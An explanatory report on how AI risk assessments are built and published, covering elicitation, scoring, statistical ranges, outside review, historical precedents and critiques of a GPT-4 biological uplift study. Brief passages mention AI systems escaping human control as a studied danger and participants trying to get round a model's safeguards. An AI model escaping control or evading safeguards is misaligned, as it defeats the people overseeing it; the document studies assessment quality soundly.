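# Publishing the methods of international AI risk research under commercial and state secrecy

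## What is a method in AI risk research, and who decides whether it is published?

AI risk research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm. It usually produces risk assessments, which are reasoned judgements of how likely and how severe a harm from an AI system is. Developers rely on these assessments to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs, and governments increasingly rely on them too. Much of the work concerns a few dangers, chiefly AI systems that help people with biological and chemical weapons, help them with cyberattacks, or escape human control.

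Most assessments centre on an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers usually describe their evaluations in a model report (also called a system card), which they publish alongside a new model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies also published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework sets out how a company plans to manage the risks of stronger models. Neither kind of document necessarily contains the method, which is everything a reader needs to see how the assessors reached their conclusion: the tasks, procedure, scoring, thresholds and reasoning.

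### The parts of a risk assessment

An assessment starts from a threat model, an imagined route to harm that specifies who would cause it, with what resources, and where an AI model would help them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability, gives an example. A small group whose members have at most an undergraduate science degree, and about $15,000 to spend, tries to make a dangerous pathogen. Difficulty with laboratory technique stops most such groups, so a model that gave them PhD-level advice on technique would be a concern.

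Assessors can hardly let anyone try the dangerous task itself, so they test a harmless one that needs similar skills, called a proxy task. In the specimen, the proxy tasks are questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The fit is never perfect. According to the specimen, about 30% of the questions concern techniques of little use in most cases of misuse.

Elicitation comes next. Testers use prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training to bring out a model's full ability. A model with no tools, a single try and its safety filter still on may fail tasks it could otherwise solve. Scoring then turns the answers into a number. A person, a program or another AI model marks them, and somebody has to decide beforehand how to handle half-right answers, refusals and crashed runs.

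A benchmark score means little without a human comparison. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined three company reports from 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores only with those of other Gemini models, which showed that it had improved somewhat. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

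A threshold is the test result above which a developer or government treats a model as dangerous enough to need extra measures. In the specimen, the threshold is 60%, the score of a human novice. A model that scores below it very probably lacks the ability being tested, while one that scores above it may have the ability and needs further testing.

The last part of a method, the reasoning from score to risk, is the least developed. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that company frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do but not for the risk itself. They instead start with a specific scenario and break it into the number of attackers, the attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage from a success. They estimate all of these for a world without AI, then choose relevant test scores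 and ask experts how far a given score would shift each estimate. A computer simulation combines the answers into a range of yearly damage. The figures may be rough, but events can contradict them. If the risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, someone can find out why.

Few readers of company documents can do that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 25% for its published risk models because the company printed a table for scoring likelihood and severity but did not explain how its staff arrived at the scores.

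### An example with sixty tasks

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 60 laboratory questions. The model solves 33 of them, or 55%. The developer's threshold is 60%, so its report declares the model below the threshold. (The developer and all the numbers are invented.)

The 60 questions are a sample of the many the testers could have asked, and another 60 would have given a somewhat different score. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that if the test were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the model's true success rate. For a score of 33 out of 60, the range is about 42% to 68%. The threshold is well inside this range, so the result does not show whether the model's true success rate is above or below the threshold.

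That range comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which suits small tests. The more common formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n the number of tasks. It gives nearly the same range here, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that its ranges tend to be too narrow on small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, the supposed 95% range contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model fails every question, the formula gives a range of zero width, as if the score were certain. They prefer the Wilson interval, which runs from 42% to 67% for the invented test and does not change the conclusion.

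The table lists some versions of the test that a reader could not rule out, or would never hear about, if the developer left one detail out of its report.

| Version of the test | Solved | Score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| As run: 60 tasks, one attempt each | 33 of 60 | 55% | 42% to 68% |
| Ten times as many tasks | 330 of 600 | 55% | 51% to 59% |
| Ten attempts at each task | 42 of 60 | 70% | 57% to 81% |
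| Six blocked or crashed runs left out | 33 of 54 | 61% | 47% to 74% |

If the developer withholds the number of tasks, a reader who sees 55% cannot tell the first row from the second. As far as chance is concerned, the claim holds with 600 tasks, because the whole range falls below 60%, but not with 60. Withholding the number can therefore hide overconfidence.

If the number of attempts is withheld, readers can't see that a score underestimates the model. Given ten tries at each task instead of one, the model solves 42 tasks, or 70%, which is above the threshold. The right score depends on the route to harm being considered. A hacker can see at once whether an attack has worked and can try again for a few cents, so the ten-attempt score better reflects the danger. For a novice who loses weeks of laboratory work with each mistake, the single-attempt score may be more accurate. A threshold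 based on people who had one try is also a poor comparison for a model that had ten. The 70% score therefore removes the basis for declaring the model below the threshold, though it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

Jumps of this size are common. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI models on finding and repairing security flaws in software. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 67.1% of the cases on an average single attempt and 79.2% when one success in four attempts was enough. GPT-6 Astra went from 64.2% to 72.8%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 57.6%, well behind GPT-6 Astra, to 73.6%, slightly ahead of it. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same instability in tests where evaluators from several governments gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking exercises.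 One model solved 45 of the exercises (57%) on some attempts and failed them on others, and the other did so on 39 (49%).

The number of attempts is only one part of elicitation. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, reports that a recent model limited to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task could usually complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. When testers raised the limit to 50 million tokens, the model could usually complete tasks that take a skilled person around four hours. An omission can also mislead in the other direction. *CT0* (2026), a paper on AI for cybersecurity, points out that OpenAI's reports on its GPT-5 series count a hacking task as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeds, which is a reasonable way to look for the upper limit of a danger. But the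 reports omit the token budget and the set-up, so nobody else can reproduce the number.

The last row of the table concerns the scoring rule. Suppose that in six of the 27 failures, the model never got to show whether it could answer because a safety filter blocked the question or the testing software crashed. Excluding those six attempts gives a score of 61%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues state that they count blocked attempts as failures, which makes sense for a test of how useful a model is to defenders. In a test for danger, the same rule could hide an ability that anyone who gets round the filter could use.

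OpenAI's report on its model o3 gives both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on a virology test. Reed and colleagues explain that OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran it in a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1.

### Conclusions, results, methods and data

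When a developer says it has published its assessment, it may mean the conclusion, the result, the method or the data. The invented developer publishes its conclusion when it writes that the model is below the threshold, and its result when it adds the figure of 55%. It publishes its method when it describes the 60 tasks, the single attempt, the treatment of crashed runs and the reasons for choosing 60%. It publishes its data when it releases the recordings of every attempt and the mark each received. A reader can learn from the method that blocked runs counted as failures, but needs the data to learn that there were six.

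The most important conclusions are often the least supported. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) distinguish the claim that a model got a certain score on a test from the claim that it is safe enough. They argue that outsiders can often reproduce the first kind of claim but rarely the second, which is the kind that justifies a release. Their view fits what Reed and colleagues found in the three company reports, which were among the most detailed of their time. All three gave scores, but none described its elicitation in full or stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions about the model's abilities.

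Publishing a method does not always mean publishing the result in a usable form. The governments described the tasks, settings and failures of their joint exercise in more than a hundred pages but called the models only "Model E" and "Model F", so a reader can criticise the procedure without knowing which product it concerns. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues released more than most. For 100 of their 250 tasks, they published the tasks, the marking programs, the model solutions and all 4,400 recorded attempts.

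### Who does the research, and who can forbid publication

Four kinds of organization assess AI risks, and their access to information differs widely. Developers have the most access, including to the model at every stage of training, versions without safeguards, the training data, and internal systems that Bengio and colleagues describe as more capable than anything on public sale. A developer's management decides what to publish, within the limits of the law, company rules and contracts.

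Government institutes such as UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's CAISI (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) work with what developers lend them and with their own government's knowledge of weapons and attackers. UK AISI has tested models since November 2023, and its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, drew on two years of that work. A government can forbid its institute to publish, most strictly by classifying the material, which legally restricts it to people with security clearance. A developer that lends an unreleased model can set its own conditions.

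A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its assessments. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently evaluators often got only the finished model, shortly before its release. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has seen more in reviewing several risk reports by the developer Anthropic. For one review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it read a version of the report with five passages that the public version leaves out, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. What an evaluator may disclose depends largely on its agreement with the developer. In an earlier review, METR (2025) asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions behind its judgement, but could not publish the answers.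 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but notes that they fall short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had pledged.

University researchers mostly work with published reports and with models that anyone can buy access to or download. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so they cannot build their own to check a developer's conclusions. They therefore tend to know the least about how a developer reached those conclusions, but they are also the freest to publish. They need almost no one's permission unless they have signed a confidentiality agreement or hold a security clearance.

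### Three audiences for a method

An organization can publish a method, share it with vetted reviewers, or keep it internal. Vetted reviewers are outsiders who may see restricted material under agreed conditions, as METR did. A single assessment can combine all three options. For example, the hypothetical developer might publish its scoring rule, show the 60 questions to a government institute, and keep secret the training technique it used to bring out the model's ability.

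McCaslin and colleagues recommend something close to the middle course for dangerous details: leave them out of the public report, give them to an independent body, and publish that body's statement about them. If even a confidential reviewer is not allowed to see the withheld material, Vishwarupe and colleagues say the developer should claim less, and in particular should not claim that its model is below a threshold.

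Researchers sometimes withhold part of a method for reasons other than commercial or state secrecy. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues kept 150 of their tasks private because developers train models on text from the internet, and a model that has seen the answers in training can pass a test without the skill. The invented developer would have the same fair reason to keep its 60 questions off the internet, but this would not justify concealing the number of questions or the fact that the model had one attempt at each.

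## Why would outsiders find errors that the assessors missed?

The hypothetical developer with the 60 laboratory questions could publish its whole method and still be wrong. Its staff might have added up the marks incorrectly, chosen proxy tasks that test the wrong skill, or overlooked the most important route to harm. The risk figure in its report doesn't account for such mistakes, since the staff would have corrected any they knew about. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out how much unknown mistakes can add to the risk. They were writing about particle accelerators, but the argument applies to any risk assessment.

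### A stated risk assumes that its own argument is sound

An assessment that puts a risk at 1% really gives the risk on the condition that its argument is sound. The risk a reader cares about has a second part, for the case in which the argument is flawed:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the developer puts the risk of serious harm from its model at 1%. A reader accepts that figure if the assessment is sound, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 10%. The reader's overall estimate of the risk is then 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2, or 2.8%.

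More than two-thirds of that total comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the developer refined its calculation until the stated risk was 0.5%, the total would fall only to 2.4%, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would bring it down to 1.9%. At some point, checking the argument for flaws becomes more useful than refining the calculation.

The effect is far larger when the stated risk is tiny. Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if the report is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the stated figure.

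Nobody can measure the chance of a flaw directly, and the 20% above is invented. The evidence from other fields is rough. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract one to ten papers in every thousand if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. That is a lower limit on the share of flawed papers, because many are never retracted. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

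A flaw could just as well have made the stated risk too high. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but they reply that when a report puts a risk near zero, almost any other value is higher. That reply is weaker when the stated risk is 1%. If the developer's mistake was to overestimate the risk, and the risk given a flaw is really 0.1%, the total falls to about 0.8%. The formula therefore shows how much a claim depends on the soundness of the argument behind it, not that AI is more dangerous than companies claim. Readers can judge that soundness only if they can see the argument.

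Ord and colleagues point out that their argument also applies to itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take a one-in-a-billion figure at face value, the remaining 10% chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

### Three places for a mistake

Ord and colleagues divide an assessment into theory, model and calculation. A calculation error can be as simple as a wrong unit. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. In a model error, the model leaves out something that the accepted theory could have covered. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Theory errors are harder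 to catch. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, and his sums were reasonable, but no one then knew that radioactivity heats the planet from within.

In an AI assessment, miscounting crashed runs would be a calculation error, and using questions about rarely needed laboratory techniques would be a model error. A theory error might be a wrong idea of what stops most attackers. Assessors can find many calculation and model errors by checking their own work, but they are badly placed to find a theory error because they would check the work against the same theory. They may also arrive at the result they hope for, a tendency that Ord and colleagues mention. A company with a model ready for sale would hope to find that the model is safe.

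The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, contained a mistake that physicists were badly placed to see because it involved reasoning about observers rather than particle physics. Some people feared that the collider might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the visible stars, and an analysis of around 30 steps put the danger below two in a billion per year. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet that survived, however rare such planets are. Correcting for this gave a lower estimate of the risk, below one in a trillion per year, so the original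 conclusion still held even though the argument for it was flawed.

### What a clean review is worth

Suppose an outside reviewer who catches 60% of serious flaws finds none in the developer's assessment. Before review, 20 out of 100 such assessments are flawed. The reviewer catches 12 of them and passes the other 8 along with the 80 sound ones. An assessment that passes therefore has an 8 in 88 chance of being flawed, or about 9%, and the total risk falls from 2.8% to about 1.8%.

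If the reviewer finds a flaw, the estimate rises to 10% until the developer repairs it. Averaged over both outcomes, the estimate is still 2.8%, so commissioning a review is not reassuring by itself. Readers have reason to be reassured when a reviewer who could have found a flaw, and was free to report it, reports none. They learn much less from a favorable review if the developer could have suppressed an unfavorable one.

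Reviewers catch more flaws when they see more of the assessment. A reviewer who reads only a summary might catch 10% of serious flaws. If that reviewer finds none, the chance of a serious flaw falls from 20% to 18%, and the total risk falls from 2.8% to 2.7%.

More reviewers help, provided they are independent. If each catches a share d of the flaws, n reviewers together miss a share (1 − d)^n. With d at 60%, two reviewers miss 16% and three miss about 6%. But the formula assumes that when one reviewer misses a flaw, the next is no more likely to miss it. Suppose instead that a quarter of serious flaws rest on an assumption everyone in the field shares, so no reviewer can see them. Each reviewer still catches 60% of all flaws, by catching 80% of the visible ones. The table compares the two cases.

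| Reviewers, none of whom finds a flaw | Flaws missed, if independent | Total risk | Flaws missed, with a shared assumption | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.8% | 100% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 40% | 1.8% | 40% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 16% | 1.3% | 28% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 6% | 1.1% | 26% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 25% | 1.5% |

When reviewers share an assumption, those after the second add almost nothing. One person from another discipline would help more than eight more colleagues. Sharing an employer can also make extra reviewers less useful, if they notice a problem but have reason to keep quiet about it.

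Ord and colleagues similarly recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that a "red team" try to prove that the danger is real while a "blue team" attempts an objective estimate. They also praise a later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for using several arguments about black holes, so that if one failed, the next would still support the conclusion.

### The reactor study of 1975

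The invented percentages only illustrate how review could work. In reactor safety, a government did publish a huge risk assessment, and outsiders criticised it in detail. The US Atomic Energy Commission paid for the study, known as WASH-1400. According to *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, sixty scientists under Norman Rasmussen of MIT produced it at a cost of three million dollars. No commercial reactor had melted down, so the team could not calculate the risk from past accidents. They drew diagrams of how valves, pumps and people could fail, estimated the chance of each failure, and combined the estimates.

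The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own staff said in their *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that they were in "substantial agreement" with the study's finding that the risk was very low. The final version of the study appeared in October 1975, with a press release that put a nearby resident's yearly chance of a fatal injury from a reactor accident at one in five billion.

Members of Congress had misgivings about the study, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed seven people to examine it. They included past critics, past defenders and some who had taken no part in the argument. In their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the general approach sound and an important advance. They could not tell whether the study had put the chance of a meltdown too high or too low, but they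 were certain that it had understated the uncertainty.

One startling mistake was in the team's estimate of the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail to work. If the rods fail independently, and each fails one time in 10,000, the chance is one in a trillion. If one failure in every hundred also disables the other two, the chance is one in a million. The team had no good reason to prefer either figure, so it multiplied the two and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been hundreds of times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the degree of arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

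Another mistake concerned a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Four valves failed after five and a half hours because they had run out of compressed air, but the study treated the timing as chance and calculated a 63% probability that they would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues observed that, by the same reasoning, a car that goes 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

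Lewis and colleagues blamed the writing as much as the mathematics for the survival of these errors through three years of public availability. They called the report "inscrutable". It was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and readers had to trace a single calculation from appendix to appendix. A large share of the people competent to review it worked for the reactor industry, "where there were surely some inhibitions". The study's staff also handled criticism poorly. One reviewer told the panel that his company had counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 remained in the final version.

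The regulator accepted the criticism in part. In January 1979 its chairman sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The commission still supported the method, and told its staff to use the study's components where the data were good enough. It also ordered that anyone who asked for the study should receive the critique with it.

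Reviewers disagreed about the size and direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compared the panel's findings with earlier reviews from the power industry's research institute, concluded that the study had probably overstated the risk by a factor of 12. But it also found the stated range of uncertainty too narrow by a factor of 13. People with different sympathies had both criticized the range as too narrow, which makes that criticism much more convincing than it would be from either review alone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission seems to have learned from the experience. It issued a later reactor risk study as a draft in 1987, substantially revised the analysis and text after outside comments, and put the second version through two more reviews.

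### The missing trial reports for Tamiflu

Critics of WASH-1400 could barely follow its method, but medical researchers who wanted to check Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments had stockpiled for pandemics, at first had very little to read. The researchers belonged to Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Their 2006 review had relied on an analysis of ten industry-funded trials, only two of which had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. When they tried to reproduce that analysis, the manufacturer, Roche, initially declined to provide the data and then sent a selection of files. The reviewers warned that their earlier evidence on complications might be unreliable.

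They decided to stop using journal articles and work from clinical study reports, the detailed accounts of trials that companies prepare for regulators. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* describes how they got about 3,200 pages from Roche in 2010, and tens of thousands more in 2011 through a freedom-of-information request to the European Medicines Agency. This was still only part of what Roche held. The documents showed how many trials there had been, and that some published articles had not reported serious adverse events that occurred in their trials. Getting full reports for Tamiflu and a similar drug took about four years, according to *Neuraminidase inhibitors for influenza* (2016). In April 2014, 107 of these reports became public, according to CEBM, an evidence-based medicine centre in Oxford.

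The full review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), came out at the same time. According to commentaries listed by CEBM, its main finding was that the drugs had a limited effect on symptoms and did not reduce hospital admissions or serious complications. This cast doubt on the main benefit for which governments had stockpiled Tamiflu.

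Other specialists disputed this. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (oseltamivir is the drug's generic name) objects that the Cochrane team analysed everyone given the drug for flu-like symptoms, including people who did not have flu. A separate analysis, funded by Roche, found a benefit only in patients with laboratory-confirmed flu. Doctors usually have to prescribe before laboratory results arrive, so the broader group is closer to practice, but the narrower group is better for learning whether the drug acts on the virus. A later analysis, *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, added newer trials to the study reports. Its patients were fairly young and few of them went to hospital, which limited what it could detect, but any effect it missed would be so small that doctors would have to treat a great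 many people to prevent one admission.

The reports did not end the argument, but they turned it into one about which patients to count, which other researchers could examine for themselves. The case also shows that reviewers need access as well as skill. In 2006, competent people working independently of Roche had accepted weak evidence when most of the trials behind it were unpublished.

### Skipjack and the case against obscurity

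State secrecy was central to the dispute over Skipjack, though it played little part in the previous two. Skipjack was a cipher (a method of scrambling messages) that the US National Security Agency designed and the government classified. In April 1993 the government proposed building it into the Clipper chip, which would protect telephone calls from eavesdroppers while letting police with legal authority decode them. Critics asked why anyone should trust a cipher they could not examine. The government responded by inviting outside experts to study it in confidence and publish their conclusions.

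Five experts agreed to review the Skipjack cipher. By late July, Brickell, Denning and colleagues had found no significant risk that anyone would break it (*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, 1993). Anyone could check part of their reasoning. A Skipjack key has 80 bits, against 56 for the standard cipher of the day, so an attacker has 2^24 times as many keys to try. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it will take 36 years, or 24 halvings, for trying every Skipjack key to cost as little as trying every key of the older cipher did in 1993.

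Readers had to take more on trust about cleverer attacks. The panel had no time for an evaluation on the agency's scale, which would have taken many years of work, so Brickell and colleagues concentrated on how the agency had designed and tested the cipher. They added some tests of their own, which agency staff helped to program and run. One of the five panel members was working on AT&T's telephone device, which used the chip. The panel disclosed all this, so readers could discount its verdict. It also limited the verdict to the cipher and left the surrounding system for a later report, because parts of that system were still being designed.

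The flaw was in the surrounding system. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, discovered that a skilled user could keep the strong encryption while defeating the feature that was supposed to let the government listen. The Los Angeles Times reported the discovery that June in *Scientist Finds Flaw in Touted ‘Clipper Chip’*. Blaze had not broken the cipher, so the panel's conclusion stood.

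The government's case for secrecy held up less well. One reason Brickell and colleagues had given for keeping the design classified was to protect police access, since anyone who knew the design could build devices that used the cipher and shut the police out. Blaze achieved much the same thing without knowing the design. Blaze's memoir of the episode, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), begins with a sample device that the agency had provided, with permission to publish the results. Most of the questions people were asking about Clipper were political or needed classified information to answer, so Blaze picked one that the hardware could help with. The agency declassified the cipher in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper.

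Both Blaze and one of the panel members worked for AT&T, the company selling the product. Some of its executives could not understand why a researcher would want to publish such a finding, but the managers of Bell Laboratories defended the decision. Sharing an employer with a panel member did not prevent Blaze's discovery, because AT&T let him publish it.

Computer security specialists had long warned against relying on a hidden design. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the idea to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Claude Shannon later restated it as "The enemy knows the system being used". Hall and colleagues accept that hiding the design of a well-built system can make an attacker's job harder. They object to making secrecy the main defence, because it gives the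 owners false confidence and keeps out the people who would have found the weaknesses and helped to repair them. They also don't want every detail published at once. Someone who finds a weakness ordinarily tells the developer privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes.

### Published and unread

Outsiders can find errors only if they read what is published, and often nobody does. The security writer Bruce Schneier, whom Hall and colleagues cite, has noted that open software is safer only if people study the code and developers fix the faults promptly. Ord and colleagues mention a widely used search routine in Java's standard libraries that contained a bug for nine years. Even WASH-1400, one of the most disputed technical reports of its day, was examined unevenly. Its risk figures depended heavily on how often operators make mistakes, yet Lewis and colleagues, whose own panel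 had no specialist in operator error, were surprised by how few comments that part had drawn.

A large number of comments does not guarantee a useful review either. The draft of WASH-1400 drew more than 1,800 pages of comments, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the responsible ones were "immersed in a sea of others".

If no one reads a published document, the number of reviewers in the earlier calculation stays at zero and the risk stays at 2.8%. A developer therefore can't cite publication alone as evidence that its assessment is sound. It would have to say who checked the work, what they looked at, and what they found.

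Errors can survive in public documents that nobody reads, but this is a better argument for paying reviewers, and for writing assessments that a stranger can follow, than for secrecy. It took an official panel a year to set out the problems with WASH-1400 in one place. When a document is public, the right reader can still find a flaw years later, as happened after five years with the accelerator, and one reader may be enough. The developer cannot always pick that reader in advance, because it may not know which kind of expertise it lacks.

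### Where AI differs

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI catastrophe are very far from tiny. A possible flaw in an assessment therefore rarely multiplies the figure by a thousand, as it did in the one-in-a-billion example, but it can still move the figure across the threshold at which a company would delay a release.

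Those figures also depend heavily on expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* treats this as a difference of degree, since the shuttle engineers had no large trials to go on either. Lewis and colleagues defend expert guesses in general, citing horse racing, where the final odds match the results very closely over the long run. But racing experts see thousands of results, and Lewis and colleagues wanted extra caution where there was no experience at all, as with the bursting of a reactor's main pressure vessel. Estimates of an AI catastrophe are closer to the pressure vessel case, because there is no record of past catastrophes to check them against. A reviewer can only ask whether the experts gave their reasons and whether others, working independently, arrive at similar numbers.

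Other parts of an AI assessment are easier to check than their counterparts in the older fields. Nobody could rerun a reactor accident, and repeating a drug trial takes years. An outsider with the tasks, the settings and access to the model can often repeat an AI test in days, and outsiders have already found errors in company assessments this way. But reviewers of AI assessments have less time. The Lewis panel reported three years after WASH-1400, when the reactors it covered were still running. AI developers often replace their leading models within a year, so a review that took three years would mostly correct the record on a model no longer in use. Outsiders would need to start before release, or concentrate on the parts of a method that a developer reuses from one model to the next.

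Some AI test material might help someone build a weapon, unlike the Tamiflu trial reports, whose release risked embarrassing a company, so Skipjack is the closest of the three precedents. Developers and governments can show such material to cleared reviewers, but the reviewers' verdicts cover only what they had the time and permission to examine.

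## Which errors in AI risk assessments have outsiders found?

Outsiders have found errors that made AI look safer than the evidence justified, and others that made it look more dangerous. In some cases they accepted a developer's conclusion but rejected the reasons for it. The errors they could find depended heavily on how much of the method they could see.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 and biological threats

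OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reports an uplift study, an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without an AI model. The participants were 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone answered five questions, one for each stage of making and releasing a biological weapon. Outside specialists marked the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model.

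GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

OpenAI made 50 comparisons between people with and without GPT-4, covering five measures in five tasks for two groups. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. At that standard, 50 tests should produce two or three false alarms even if GPT-4 makes no difference. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% limit by the number of tests. If OpenAI corrected for all 50, a difference counted as significant only if chance would produce one that large less than 0.1% of the time.

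The stricter limit is very demanding for a small trial. With 25 people on each side, an ordinary test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individual scores typically vary). Under the stricter limit, the difference has to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance. GPT-4 could therefore have helped people a good deal without the trial detecting it.

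Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction. It is meant for researchers who search data without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. OpenAI had already acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction. It also wrote in its report that in this kind of work a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm, which is a good argument against the test it chose.

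The words "at most" are unsupported whichever test is right, because failing to rule out zero benefit does not rule out a large one. To support an upper limit, OpenAI needed to give the top of a confidence interval and explain why a benefit of that size would be acceptable. It admitted that it did not know what size of benefit would be dangerous.

Some of the criticism was also weak. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score OpenAI considered concerning, compared with one of the 25 without it. Marcus called this a fourfold increase, but if those five experts had been divided between the two groups at random, at least four would have ended up in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Marcus also compared the results on the five tasks to five coin flips all landing heads, which has a 1 in 32 chance. However, the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened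 to include the better biologists, all five results would tend to favor that group. Marcus did ask for a larger trial to settle the matter.

OpenAI's trial can't show that experts gain more from AI than students do, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. Readers know about this problem because OpenAI disclosed it.

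OpenAI withheld the questions and the marking scheme, apart from a sample, to avoid helping attackers. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, could still criticise the scoring rule that gave participants no credit for later steps if they missed an early one. Under that rule, someone who knew nearly everything could score about as badly as someone who knew nothing. Walsh also objected that the experiment used only one threat scenario, but OpenAI wrote that each question concerned a different process and a different biological agent. Without the full set of questions, readers cannot tell how varied they were, or whether they covered what makes a biological weapon hard to produce.

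Walsh made a related complaint about a study that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published the same month. RAND had 15 teams of three plan a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some without, and found no significant difference between the two groups. It did not name the chatbots, so nobody could check whether another model would have changed the result. RAND also added a team with long experience of chatbots partway through, and its average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. RAND took this as a sign that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

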